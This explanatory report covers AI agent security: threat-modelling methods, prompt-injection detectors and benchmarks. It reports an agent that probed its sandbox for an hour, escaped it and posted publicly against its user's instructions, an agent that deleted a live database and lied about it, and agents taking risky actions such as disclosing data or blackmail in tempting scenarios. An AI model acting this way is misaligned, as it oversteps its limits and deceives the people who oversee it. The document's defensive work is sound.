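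The study found that giving agents skills, or practical know-how, makes them more likely to act on harmful requests. Its title could also suggest that harmless skills make agents dangerous on innocent tasks, which the study didn't measure. Agents took unsafe actions on 53.4% of harmful requests when their skills were relevant to the request, compared with 43.4% when the skills were chosen at random. In a closer comparison, 50 of 151 runs that had been safe without skills became unsafe with them. In 24 of those 50, the agent did something unsafe but never completed the harmful task, so an attack success rate would have counted them as failed attacks.

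### Risky actions considered and taken

*The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su et al., 2026) tried to measure misalignment, which it defines as a harmful action by a properly working agent in a situation where nobody has harmful intentions. This definition excludes attacks and malfunctions but covers both overeagerness and a model's own aims.

Language models wrote the workplace scenarios, each with a safe way to finish the job and a circumstance that made a risky shortcut tempting. In one, a hospital's assistant is falling behind on summaries of patient records, and it has a tool that uploads files to an outside service. The agent wrote out its reasoning as it worked and could make up to ten tool calls. A judge model, GPT-4o, then read the transcript and decided whether the agent had considered the risky action and whether it had taken it. On a sample of 60 transcripts, human reviewers agreed with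 the first verdict 97% of the time and the second 95% of the time.

Across 21 models, agents considered the risky action in an average of 24.8% of scenarios and took it in 20.9%, so they took it about five out of every six times they considered it. Claude 4.5 had the lowest rate of risky actions, at 10.7%. It considered them fairly often but more often held back. Rates differed greatly by type of harm, with agents disclosing sensitive data in 41.5% of the scenarios that tempted them to, but resorting to blackmail in only 0.3%.

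Models seem to recognise more risks than they avoid. When the researchers described the situations to GPT-4.1 and asked it to choose between a safe and a risky action, it chose the risky one 13.5% of the time. When it acted as an agent with tools, it took the risky action in 20% of the scenarios. A model's answers to questions about ethics are therefore a poor guide to what it will do during a task.

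The 20.9% figure, like the overeagerness rates, comes from scenarios designed to tempt the agent, so it is a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. It is also weak evidence that models have aims of their own. The researchers sorted the scenarios by motives such as power seeking and avoiding oversight, but they built those motives into the scenarios and did not observe them in the models. When they read 20 of the bad cases themselves, they found that in 16 the agent had put something like speed or convenience ahead of safety, which looks more like overeagerness than a model pursuing its own aims.

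Chen and colleagues also gave 400 of GPT-4.1's transcripts to Llama Guard 4, an off-the-shelf safety classifier from Meta. About 80 contained a risky action. The classifier flagged six of the 400, and only one of those six contained a risky action, which is no better than picking at random. Meta built Llama Guard to recognise harmful content, and a request to upload a patient's file to speed up the work contains nothing that looks harmful.

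### A public post against instructions

In July 2026, OpenAI described a case in which an agent went against its user's wishes and did irreversible harm, with no attacker involved. The company was testing a model, built to work unattended for long periods, on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. When the model found an improvement, it instead followed the contest's instructions and submitted its results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

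The model was running in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to block outside access. It spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and posted the result. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task when they hit the same barrier.

The contest's instructions had the same effect as a prompt injection, because they were outside text asking for something the user had forbidden. But they were written honestly for all entrants and contained nothing for an observation detector to flag. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs. This may have contributed to the post, though OpenAI doesn't say it was the cause, and forgetting alone would not explain why the model spent an hour getting past a barrier. Overeagerness seems the best explanation, since the model was still trying to complete the contest task and nothing in the account suggests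 a separate aim.

A check that compared the proposed post with the instruction to use only Slack would have had reason to block it, whatever led the agent to propose it. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

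## How is a threat model for an agent drawn up?

A developer should be able to learn from a threat model how much a risk, such as an instruction planted in an email, matters for a particular agent and what to do about it. Many teams don't draw one up. Leath and Huang (2026) write in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* that the security teams they talk to have agents in production but no threat models for them.

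Security engineers were drawing up threat models for ordinary software long before agents existed, and their methods still do most of the job.

### The classical tools

A threat model usually starts with a data-flow diagram. Boxes show outside parties (the user, the plumber), processes that handle data, and places that store it. Arrows show data moving between them, and a line across an arrow marks a trust boundary.

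The analyst then takes each box and arrow in turn and looks for six kinds of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised the scheme at Microsoft in the 1990s. Each kind of threat violates a property that a secure system should have:

| Category | Property it violates | Example with the bill-paying assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | A stranger's email claims to come from the plumber |
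| Tampering | Integrity | Somebody alters the account number in a stored bill |
| Repudiation | Accountability | After a payment, nobody can show whether the user asked for it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | The assistant puts the user's account number in a web search |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of junk email stops the assistant from finding the bill |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A stranger with no access to the bank account gets the assistant to pay him |

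An attack tree works in the opposite direction, from a harm back to its causes. The harm is at the root, and the branches below it are the ways of bringing it about. Some branches are alternatives, any one of which is enough, and others are joint conditions that must all hold for the attack to succeed. The security expert Bruce Schneier popularised the method in 1999. An attack tree is better than STRIDE for checking whether a defence blocks every route to a particular harm, but less suited to finding threats that nobody had thought of.

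### What agents change

In a diagram of ordinary software, an arrow labelled "email text" carries data, and the analyst can read the program to see what happens to it. If the arrow leads to a language model, the same text may also act as a command. Microsoft treats the step that assembles the prompt as a separate security boundary, because that step combines text from different sources and people make unspoken assumptions about which parts to trust. It also reports that many teams find their AI systems more likely to fail in the gaps between components than at the obvious boundaries.

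The model also chooses the control flow, the order in which actions happen. A conventional bill-paying program would have one path from an email to a payment, which its programmer wrote and an analyst could inspect. In an agent, any text in the history may influence any tool call. An assistant with five sources of text and five tools has 25 possible paths, and each new tool adds five more. Ruling out a path requires removing its source or tool, or adding a check between them, because reading the code can't rule it out.

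Memory adds paths from one session to another. A diagram of a single session would show the assistant's saved notes as an ordinary data store, but not that their contents may have come from a stranger's email months ago.

STRIDE handles some of this better than its critics suggest. An analyst can draw the model, the harness, the history and the memory as separate boxes. This gets round much of the objection raised by the security company Bishop Fox in *Taking Maestro in Stride*, that STRIDE breaks down because an agent is a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor all at once. The categories also fit fairly well, since a forged sender is spoofing and a confused deputy is elevation of privilege. But STRIDE was made for finding attacks, and it has no natural place for an agent that deletes the wrong backup while trying to be helpful. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*,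 similarly says that existing methods often miss cases where an agent's goals diverge from its intended purpose.

### Frameworks made for agents

OWASP, a community that publishes free guidance on software security, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. It is a checklist of things that go wrong, and according to OWASP (2025), more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed to it. The list isn't organised by stage of the loop, but most of its entries fit one:

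| Entry | What goes wrong | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Outside text replaces the user's goal | Perceive, then decide |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Decide |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with authority that it should not have | Act |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool, prompt or server from outside is malicious | Perceive |
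| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Decide and act |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False content in the memory or history steers the agent | Perceive |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Somebody forges or alters a message between agents | Perceive |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One agent's error spreads through others | None |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person believes a false assurance from the agent | None |
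| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its purpose and may conceal it | Decide, in part |

Cascading failures don't fit into any single stage because they involve several agents' loops. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, gives the example of a monitoring agent that mistakes ordinary network traffic for an attack. Other agents accept the alert and start shutting systems down. Each of them may be responding sensibly to what it received, so a check on any one loop could easily miss the failure.

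Sotiropoulos's example of human-agent trust exploitation resembles the plumber's bill. A poisoned memory entry influences an assistant's check of policy requirements. The assistant then tells a finance worker that a supplier payment is safe because it has verified the requirements, and the worker approves the fraudulent payment. The damage comes from a sentence addressed to a person, which is neither an observation nor a tool call. Rogue agents also fit only in part, for the same reason. Sotiropoulos cites the Replit agent that deleted a live database and then, in the words of Replit's chief executive, "hid it and lied about it". A check on proposed calls might have stopped the deletion, but it would not have caught the lie.

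The entries overlap, because some describe causes and others consequences. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes a chain in which a hijacked goal leads to tool misuse, then to cascading failures and finally to misplaced human trust. An analyst who treated these as four separate problems might add four defences where one early check would be enough. The forged bill is also easy to misclassify. An assistant deceived by the bill still has the user's goal, so the bill belongs under ASI06, which covers false content in the current history as well as in long-term memory.

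In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) say that none of the ten risks is theoretical, but they name an incident for only six. Sotiropoulos's slides illustrate the other four (privilege abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures and misplaced trust) only with scenarios. The evidence for these four is therefore thinner, though they may still be important.

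The slides also match the entries to types of agent, which helps a small team decide where to start. For an assistant built into an office product, Sotiropoulos picks out goal hijack, memory poisoning and misplaced trust. For a single agent that a company builds itself, he lists seven entries, leaving out the supply chain, communication between agents and cascading failures. His list for agents that use outside suppliers' tools omits goal hijack, even though it is a serious risk for them too, so the lists can't be treated as complete.

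SANS, a company that trains security staff, claims in *SEC536* that eight of the ten threats are failures of identity and authorisation. This is true only if "authorisation" includes knowing whose wishes the agent is carrying out, which ordinary access control doesn't establish. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise says that a valid credential may allow access to a system without settling what its holder may do there.

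MAESTRO groups threats by where in the system they arise, whereas OWASP's list groups them by what goes wrong. Huang devised MAESTRO, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published it in February 2025. It divides an agent system into seven layers: the underlying model, data operations, the agent framework, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and monitoring, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents and users. The analyst splits the system into these layers, lists the threats in each, looks for threats that cross layers, assesses the risks, plans defences, puts them in place, and keeps monitoring.

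The search across layers is the most useful part. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks in through the infrastructure, plants false data in the agent's data store and so corrupts the next version of the model. MAESTRO also covers attacks on security tools. An attacker may try to evade or take over an AI system that looks for attacks, or tamper with the logs it relies on. This matters to anyone planning to use a judge model (a language model that rules on what an agent reads or proposes to do), because the judge may have to read the attacker's text as well.

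MAESTRO is less helpful for someone building a small assistant on a rented model. Many of its roughly 50 threats, such as model theft or benchmark manipulation, are mainly the supplier's concern. None of the layers lists indirect prompt injection by name, although "agent goal manipulation" and "compromised RAG pipelines" (RAG is the retrieval of documents for a model to read) cover parts of it. A later guide, also called *MAESTRO*, presents the method as a complement to OWASP's threat list, which seems the right way to use it.

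ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, is a catalogue of what attackers do. It separates attackers' aims at each point of an attack (tactics) from the ways to achieve them (techniques). Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 42 case studies as of November 2025. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists October additions that include poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration and sending data out through its tool calls. Zenity, a security company that worked with MITRE on the agent techniques, explains that attackers can hide sensitive information in the arguments of a call that looks legitimate, such as one that updates a customer record or generates an image, a route that an analyst thinking only of email could miss.

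ATLAS is most helpful for filling in the lower branches of an attack tree. It also gives teams a shared vocabulary, and Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) reports that teams without one often overlook security risks or treat them as boxes to tick. But it catalogues adversaries' methods, so it won't help teams find honest mistakes or overeager actions.

Microsoft's guidance fills that gap and is the best of the four on deciding what matters. Besides attacks, it covers users who rely on an agent's output without checking it. It recommends studying how the system actually works rather than how the design documents describe it, and deciding early which actions the system must never take. It has no numbered catalogue of threats, so an analyst would still want OWASP's list.

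### Two quick screens

A full threat model takes time, and two short tests can show whether an agent's combination of abilities is dangerous in the first place.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving an agent all of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images under an attacker's control to reach the model
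- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal data

An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect the user's data and send it out. External communication includes loading an image from a website or showing the user a link to click, since the address of the image or link can contain the data.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's test. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

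- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can have access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

If a task needs all three and the agent cannot start a new session with an empty history, the agent should not work autonomously. It needs supervision, through either human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

Side by side, the two danger conditions are:

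    lethal trifecta:         untrusted content
                         and private data
                         and external communication

    breaks the Rule of Two:  untrusted content
                         and (private data or sensitive systems)
                         and (external communication or changes of state)

Every agent with the lethal trifecta also breaks the Rule of Two, but the reverse isn't true. An agent that reads web pages and can delete files on a company's live server, but can't send anything out, passes Willison's test because it can't leak data. It fails Meta's because a planted instruction could make it wipe the server. Willison's test works for data theft, which is what he was writing about, but Meta's is better for an agent that can spend money or delete things.

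Willison tells people who combine tools themselves to avoid the trifecta, whereas Meta accepts an agent with all three properties if it is supervised. Meta also lets an agent change configuration partway through a session. The agent could, for example, browse the internet without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

The phrase "within a session" leaves a gap when an agent has long-term memory. Suppose the assistant reads a stranger's email in one session, with no access to the bank, and saves a note. In the next session it has access to the bank but opens no email. Each session seems to have only two of the properties, yet the stranger's false account number can reach the payment tool through the note. To apply the rule, the analyst has to count the notes as an untrustworthy input.

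The bill-paying assistant fails both tests. It reads email from strangers, has access to a private inbox and a bank account, and makes payments. It needs all three because the bills come from outside and its purpose is to pay them. Under Meta's rule, the payments therefore need human approval or some other reliable check. Approval is simpler, but if the assistant asks the user to approve 120.00 to an account ending in 731, the user probably won't know whether that is the plumber's account. Meta warns that users may approve requests without checking them, and that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes. Deciding what the user needs to see before approving a payment takes a proper threat model.

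### The bill-paying assistant worked through

Suppose the assistant has five tools, which search the inbox, open a message, send an email, list past payments and make a payment. It saves notes between sessions, and outside suppliers provide its email and banking tools.

The most important **asset** is the money, followed by the private contents of the inbox and the payment history. The saved notes need to be accurate because later payments may depend on them. Real bills also need to be paid on time, so the system can't protect the money by blocking every payment. The user also needs a reliable record of what the assistant did and why.

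Two actions seem worth ruling out completely: sending bank details by email, and paying an account whose number comes only from an email. The second rule will inconvenience the user once for each new payee, such as a newly hired plumber.

**Who can write to each input.** Five kinds of text reach the model besides the developer's own instructions:

- The user writes the request, though a website's prefilled link can put words in it.
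- The suppliers write the tool descriptions.
- Anyone who knows the user's address can write the subject, body and attachments of an email. The email service records the sender.
- The bank writes most of the payment history, but whoever sends the user money usually chooses the reference that appears beside it.
- The assistant writes its own notes, and anyone whose text it has read may have influenced them.

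The payment references are easy to overlook. A stranger who sends the user a penny may be able to include a message that the assistant will read, in a record that looks as if it came entirely from the bank.

**Trust boundaries.** In this simplified data-flow diagram, each vertical bar marks a trust boundary:

    user's request -----------------+
    tool descriptions --------|-----+
    emails -------------------|-----+--> model --> proposed call --|--> bank, email
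    payment history ----------|-----+                  |
    saved notes --------------|-----+                  |
         ^                                             |
         +-----------------------|---------------------+

Saved notes cross a boundary twice, when the assistant writes them and when a later session reads them. The better time to check a note is when the assistant writes it, because the email that prompted it is still in the history. By the time a later session reads the note, the email's author may be impossible to trace.

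**An attack tree.** The harm at the root is that money goes to the wrong account:

    Money goes to the wrong account                     (any of 1, 2, 3)

    1  The assistant follows an attacker's instruction  (any of)
         a  in an email
         b  in a payment reference
         c  in a tool description
         d  in a saved note

    2  The assistant believes a false account number    (both of)
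         2.1  the number reaches it                     (any of)
                a  in a forged bill from a stranger
                b  in a bill from the plumber's own hijacked email account
                c  in a saved note
                d  in a record from a dishonest banking tool
         2.2  nothing compares it with a record that the attacker cannot alter

    3  The assistant makes a mistake                    (any of)
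         a  it picks the wrong tradesman
         b  it copies the account number wrongly

Branch 2 succeeds only if both of its conditions hold, so a defence that removes 2.2 blocks the whole branch even if nobody recognises a forged bill. A record from the same dishonest tool would not remove 2.2.

All three branches end in the same call to the payment tool, so the strongest check naturally belongs there. Suppose the harness keeps a list of account numbers that the user has confirmed, and asks the user before paying any other. This check blocks every route in branch 2 and most of those in branch 1, and catches nearly all wrongly copied numbers. It doesn't help with 3a, because the electrician is on the list too. It also adds a branch to the tree, in which an attacker persuades the user to confirm a false number, perhaps with an email about a change of bank.

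It is more useful to rank the branches of an attack tree by the effort and money each would take than by its probability. Engineers who study accidental breakdowns use similar trees and multiply the probabilities along the branches, but this doesn't work well for attacks, because an attacker looks for whichever branch is open.

An email with a planted instruction costs almost nothing and can go to thousands of people, but current models usually resist the familiar forms. A forged bill is more likely to work but harder to send in bulk, because the attacker has to know that the user owes a plumber money. An attacker who hijacks the plumber's email account gets a list of customers with unpaid bills and a genuine address to write from. A dishonest banking tool takes the most effort to set up and could affect every user who installs it.

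The harm depends mainly on whether the user can get the money back. A known electrician will probably return a mistaken payment, but a thief won't.

Teams traditionally multiply likelihood by harm, but Microsoft argues against this for systems with many users. Suppose mistakes misdirect one payment in 1,000, at an average cost of 50, and thieves take 5,000 once in every 100,000 payments. Both cost an average of 0.05 per payment, but most households can absorb a loss of 50, while 5,000 might be their savings. Microsoft would prioritise harms by severity and use likelihood to choose the response. Frequent failures need automatic checks, and rare, severe ones may justify human review. This can go too far, since a team that ignored likelihood when setting priorities would spend its time on whichever disaster was easiest to imagine, but it works here because all the serious threats are plausible.

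False account numbers in forged or hijacked bills rank first because they are plausible, costly and hard to notice. Planted instructions in emails rank second because attackers try them often but succeed less often. Poisoned notes and malicious tools rank third because they are rarer, though their results are equally serious. The assistant's own mistakes are probably the most common problem, but they rank last because they are usually the least expensive. Every payment still needs an automatic check to catch them. This order is a judgement, and a company paying large invoices to hundreds of suppliers might reasonably rank mistakes higher.

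### Where the evidence is visible

The last step is to identify where a detector could find evidence of each threat. The table assumes that the observation detector reads incoming text and any record of who sent it, and that the decision detector has the proposed call, the user's request, the bill and the earlier calls. "Both" means that either detector could catch the threat alone.

| Threat | Where the evidence is visible | What a check would look for |
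|---|---|---|
| An email tells the assistant to pay a stranger | Both | A command addressed to the assistant, or a payee unrelated to the request |
| A tool description contains an instruction about payments | Both | The same signs, with the description screened before the first call |
| Text in an email imitates the plumber's address | Observation | A mismatch with the sender that the email service recorded |
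| The assistant pays the electrician by mistake or as a favour | Proposed call | A payee that doesn't fit "please pay the plumber" |
| The assistant pays 12,000 for a bill of 120.00 | Proposed call | An amount that differs from the bill |
| The assistant makes three payments of 400 to avoid a limit of 500 | Proposed call | The total across all the calls |
| The user's account number goes out in an email | Proposed call | Private data in the arguments |
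| A genuine-looking bill contains a false account number | Neither | Where the account number came from |
| A note saved months ago contains a false account number | Neither | The source of the note |
| A dishonest banking tool returns a false record | Neither | A record from an independent source |
| The assistant wrongly tells the user that it has verified a bill | Neither | Whether the verification took place |

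An observation detector working alone could catch three of these eleven threats, and a decision detector could catch six. These counts don't measure protection, because the threats aren't equally likely. But screening what the agent reads cannot be the only defence, because four of the threats leave evidence only in the proposed call.

The observation detector should screen text wherever a stranger's words enter the history. For this assistant, that includes emails, attachments and payment references. It also includes tool descriptions, which the detector should check before the first call and whenever they change. The detector should also screen each note before the assistant saves it. Screening the note when a later session reads it would be much less useful, because "the plumber has changed banks" looks like something the user might have said.

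The decision detector should run before any call to the tools that make payments or send emails, and before the step that saves a note. Listing past payments sends nothing to a stranger and changes nothing, so it can go unchecked as long as the banking tool is trustworthy. The detector also needs the bill and a record of earlier calls. Without the bill it cannot detect that 12,000 is wrong, and without the record it would pass each payment of 400.

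To catch the false account numbers, the system has to check where each number came from. A more accurate detector of either kind wouldn't help much, because neither the text nor the call contains anything wrong that it could recognise. The harness can store a source with every account number, such as "typed by the user", "paid last year without dispute" or "found in an email today". It can pay the first two without asking and stop for the third. Ordinary code can apply this rule, so planted text can't create an exception. The harness has to keep the list itself, outside the assistant's notes and out of reach of the banking tool's supplier.

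When the harness does stop, it should write the approval message from its own records, so that it never presents a false assurance from the assistant as fact. The message should say that the account number comes from today's email and differs from the one the user paid last year. The user can then ring the plumber on a number that doesn't come from the bill.

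## How accurate must a detector be to be useful?

A detector that screens everything an agent reads must almost never flag harmless text, because almost all of the text is harmless. Even a small false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. If an agent reads fifty items during a task, the detector also has fifty chances to interrupt it wrongly.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

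Suppose a detector has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and it screens a million tool outputs. The result depends heavily on how many of them contain an attack:

| | 1 in 100 is an attack | 1 in 10,000 is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks among the million outputs | 10,000 | 100 |
| True alarms | 9,500 | 95 |
| False alarms | 9,900 | 9,999 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 49% | 0.9% |

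The share of alarms that are real is the detector's precision. If π is the share of outputs that contain an attack, and TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates, then

    precision = π · TPR / ( π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR )

When attacks are rare, catching more of them barely improves precision. In the right-hand column, a detector that caught all 100 attacks would still have a precision of only 1%. For half of its alarms to be real, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500.

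Nobody knows what share of the content a typical agent reads contains an attack. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on about 8 web pages in every million. At that rate, this detector would raise about 1,300 false alarms for each real one. The share could be much higher in the inbox of someone a criminal has targeted.

Most published tests use far more attacks than that. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors that examine records of agent sessions. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. When the researchers assumed that attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions, one of their detectors raised 12 false alarms for every real one.

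That detector's precision also depended on the harmless sessions in the test. It was 11.7% with ordinary sessions and 3.9% with harmless sessions that were hard to tell from attacks. A precision figure therefore means little without a description of the harmless items as well as the attacks.

A detector with low precision can still be useful. At 1 attack in 10,000, the detector in the table raises about 105 false alarms for each attack it catches. If each takes the user a minute to check, checking them takes less than two hours per attack caught, which is worthwhile to prevent the theft of someone's savings. But many attacks would fail even without the detector. If the agent would have ignored nine out of ten, the user would spend nearly 18 hours on false alarms for each theft prevented, and few users would still be reading the warnings carefully by then.

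### Interrupted tasks

For the user, the more noticeable figure is how often a harmless task gets interrupted. Let f be the false-positive rate and n the number of observations in the task. If the detector's errors are independent, all n observations pass with probability (1 − f)^n, so

    P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − f)^n

| False-positive rate | 10 observations | 50 observations | 200 observations |
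|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |

A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% per observation would interrupt 39% of harmless tasks that have 50 observations. As a rule of thumb, the false-positive rate has to be below the acceptable share of interrupted tasks divided by the number of observations per task. A developer who can accept interruptions in 5% of these 50-observation tasks needs a rate of about 0.1%.

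Running fewer checks also helps. If the bill-paying assistant reads 50 messages to find a bill and then makes one payment, a check on the payment runs only once. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it would interrupt 1 task in 100.

The independence assumption fails when a detector makes the same mistake on similar outputs. For example, if it wrongly flags the format of one tool's output, it will interrupt every task that uses that tool and may never interrupt the others. Whatever the pattern of errors, if each of a task's n observations has the same false-positive rate f, the chance of an interruption is at least f and at most n times f. For f = 1% and n = 50, that is between 1% and 50%.

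*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measured how often fifteen detectors raised false alarms on tool outputs and how many tasks those alarms would have interrupted. Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task in *AgentDojo*, with no attack and no language model involved, so every alarm was false. The tasks had an average of 3.5 outputs each. One detector flagged 30.1% of outputs and would have interrupted 69.1% of tasks, close to the 71% expected if false alarms were independent and every task had 3.5 outputs. Another flagged 31.9% of outputs but would have interrupted only 53.6% of tasks, compared with an expected 74%. Variation in task length explains some of that gap, but most of it probably reflects errors concentrated in certain tasks. When errors are concentrated this way, fewer tasks are interrupted, but the same ones are interrupted every time.

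### AUROC and low false-positive rates

Researchers often summarise a detector with a single number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to loose. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless item, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

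AUROC is convenient because it doesn't require choosing a threshold and doesn't depend on the share of attacks in the data. But much of the area under the curve comes from thresholds that nobody could use, such as one that flags 30% of harmless text.

Consider two invented detectors. Detector A scores 60% of attacks higher than any harmless item and the rest no better than chance, so its AUROC is 0.8. Detector B scores every attack above 90% of harmless items but below the other 10%, perhaps because those are articles that quote prompt injections, so its AUROC is 0.9. At a false-positive rate of 1%, A catches about 60% of attacks and B catches none.

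Liu found that giving one detector the user's request along with the tool output raised its AUROC from 0.86 to 0.91. But the share of attacks it caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 20.1% to 9.0%.

Measuring how many attacks a detector catches at a fixed, low false-positive rate is more informative. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) did this in *PromptShield* at a rate of 0.1%, where their own detector caught 65.3% of attacks and the best earlier one caught 9.4%. Their test set contains single prompts and no tool calls. They also point out that a company screening all the traffic to its model needs an especially low rate, because so much of that traffic is ordinary chat, which hardly ever contains an injection. Liu used a rate of 1%, which is too high for an agent with long tasks.

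A developer has to choose the threshold before seeing the agent's traffic. Liu chose it using the same harmless outputs used to test the detectors, which, as Liu acknowledges, favours the detectors. Abbasi and colleagues set theirs on training data and then hid the names of all the tools, so that every tool looked new. One detector's false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66%, and another's from 4.5% to 74%. Developers who give an agent new tools should therefore recheck the threshold on that agent's own traffic.

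Confirming a very low false-positive rate also takes a lot of harmless text. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 independent harmless outputs with no false alarms. Liu's replay of *AgentDojo* produced 339 harmless outputs, so even zero false alarms there would only rule out rates above about 0.9%. *AgentShield* (2026) checked for false alarms by running the 97 harmless *AgentDojo* tasks five times each, but those 485 runs provide less evidence than 485 different tasks would.

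### *AgentDojo*

Many studies of these detectors use *AgentDojo*, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024 with four applications:

| Application | Tools | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Example of an attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar and files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | Send the user's Facebook security code to the attacker |
| Slack (team chat and web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | Send a colleague a phishing link |
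| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | Send as much money as possible to the attacker |

Pairing every user task with every attacker's goal in the same application gives 629 test cases. The set has since grown to more than 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

Each application has a state, such as the contents of an inbox or the balance of an account. Some of the places where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email, have a placeholder that the tester replaces with the planted instruction. Ordinary code then checks the final state to see whether the user's task was completed and whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a judge model because an instruction that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

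They report three rates:

- benign utility, the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack
- utility under attack, the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task without doing anything the attacker wanted
- the attack success rate

All three matter, because a detector that blocked every tool output would bring the attack success rate to zero while making the agent useless.

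An attack counts as successful only if the agent achieves the whole goal. In one attack from the 2024 tests, the goal was to make the agent book a hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. This attack never succeeded, because the agent often did only one of the two things. But a partly completed attack can still harm the user, who may have to pay for the hotel.

Researchers still use *AgentDojo* widely in 2026, and not only to test whole agents, its original purpose. Liu took harmless and poisoned tool outputs from it to test detectors, and Abbasi and colleagues used recordings of past runs. *StepGuard* (2026) uses a model to check tool calls before they reach the tools, and measures both attack success and completed tasks. It adds a newer test set, *AgentDyn*, with longer tasks in which some third-party instructions are helpful, so an agent can't pass by ignoring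 every instruction it reads.

The main weakness of *AgentDojo* is that its standard attacks are familiar. Abbasi and colleagues found at least one of five fixed strings in 99.6% of the recorded runs in which an attack succeeded, and in none of the harmless runs. Searching for those strings gives an AUROC of 0.998, so a detector can get an almost perfect score without recognising any other attack. Debenedetti and colleagues had warned that a fixed set of attacks would have limited use and designed *AgentDojo* so that others could add new ones, but many studies use only its built-in attacks.

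It also leaves out some of the threats described earlier. All its attackers want the agent to take an action the user did not ask for, so it has no case like a forged bill that the agent pays in good faith. The original version has no images and doesn't test an agent that receives several tasks in a row while an old injection stays in its history.

### *InjecAgent*, *BIPIA* and *τ-bench*

*InjecAgent*, also from 2024, gives the model a single poisoned tool output and measures whether it follows the planted instruction. The model doesn't have to find the output or plan a longer task, and the test doesn't measure whether the model finishes the user's work. In 2026 the test is also a convenient source of attack texts.

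*BIPIA* plants instructions in emails, tables and programming advice, then has a model use that material to answer a question or repair code. It covers attacks that *AgentDojo* lacks, such as getting the model to write its answer backwards or do an unrelated task. Developers still compare detectors on it, although its documents look quite different from the structured records that many tools return.

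*τ-bench* simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. It contains no attacks, so Liu obtained 1,533 harmless tool outputs from it to measure false alarms. To measure detection as well, Liu planted *InjecAgent*'s 62 attacks in product names, which a marketplace seller could plausibly write.

Doing well on one of these sets doesn't reliably predict doing well on the others. The detector that came first of fifteen on *BIPIA* came thirteenth on *AgentDojo*. Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on a synthetic set called *AgentDrift*, and none did better than chance on *AgentDojo*, though one of the designs reached 0.996 when they trained it on *AgentDojo* itself. All four sets are most useful for ruling detectors out, because a detector that fails on these well-known attacks probably won't do better against new ones. A pass is weaker evidence, since the detector may only have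 learned patterns specific to that set.

### Counting the right tool as an attack

A test can also give the wrong answer because of how it defines a successful attack. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) examined a benchmark that counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted. Under that rule, an assistant that ignored the stranger's email and paid the right plumber would count as hijacked, because it used the payment tool.

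Shaw scored the same 258 attack runs in two ways. Counting any use of the target tool as a success gave an attack success rate of 21.7%. Checking the arguments as well, such as the address an email was sent to, gave 1.2%. In 53 of the runs, the agent used the target tool but didn't do what the attacker wanted.

This kind of error can make a bad detector look good. A detector that blocked every use of the target tool would cut the measured attack success rate from 21.7% to zero, but nearly all of the blocked calls that produced this drop would be legitimate.

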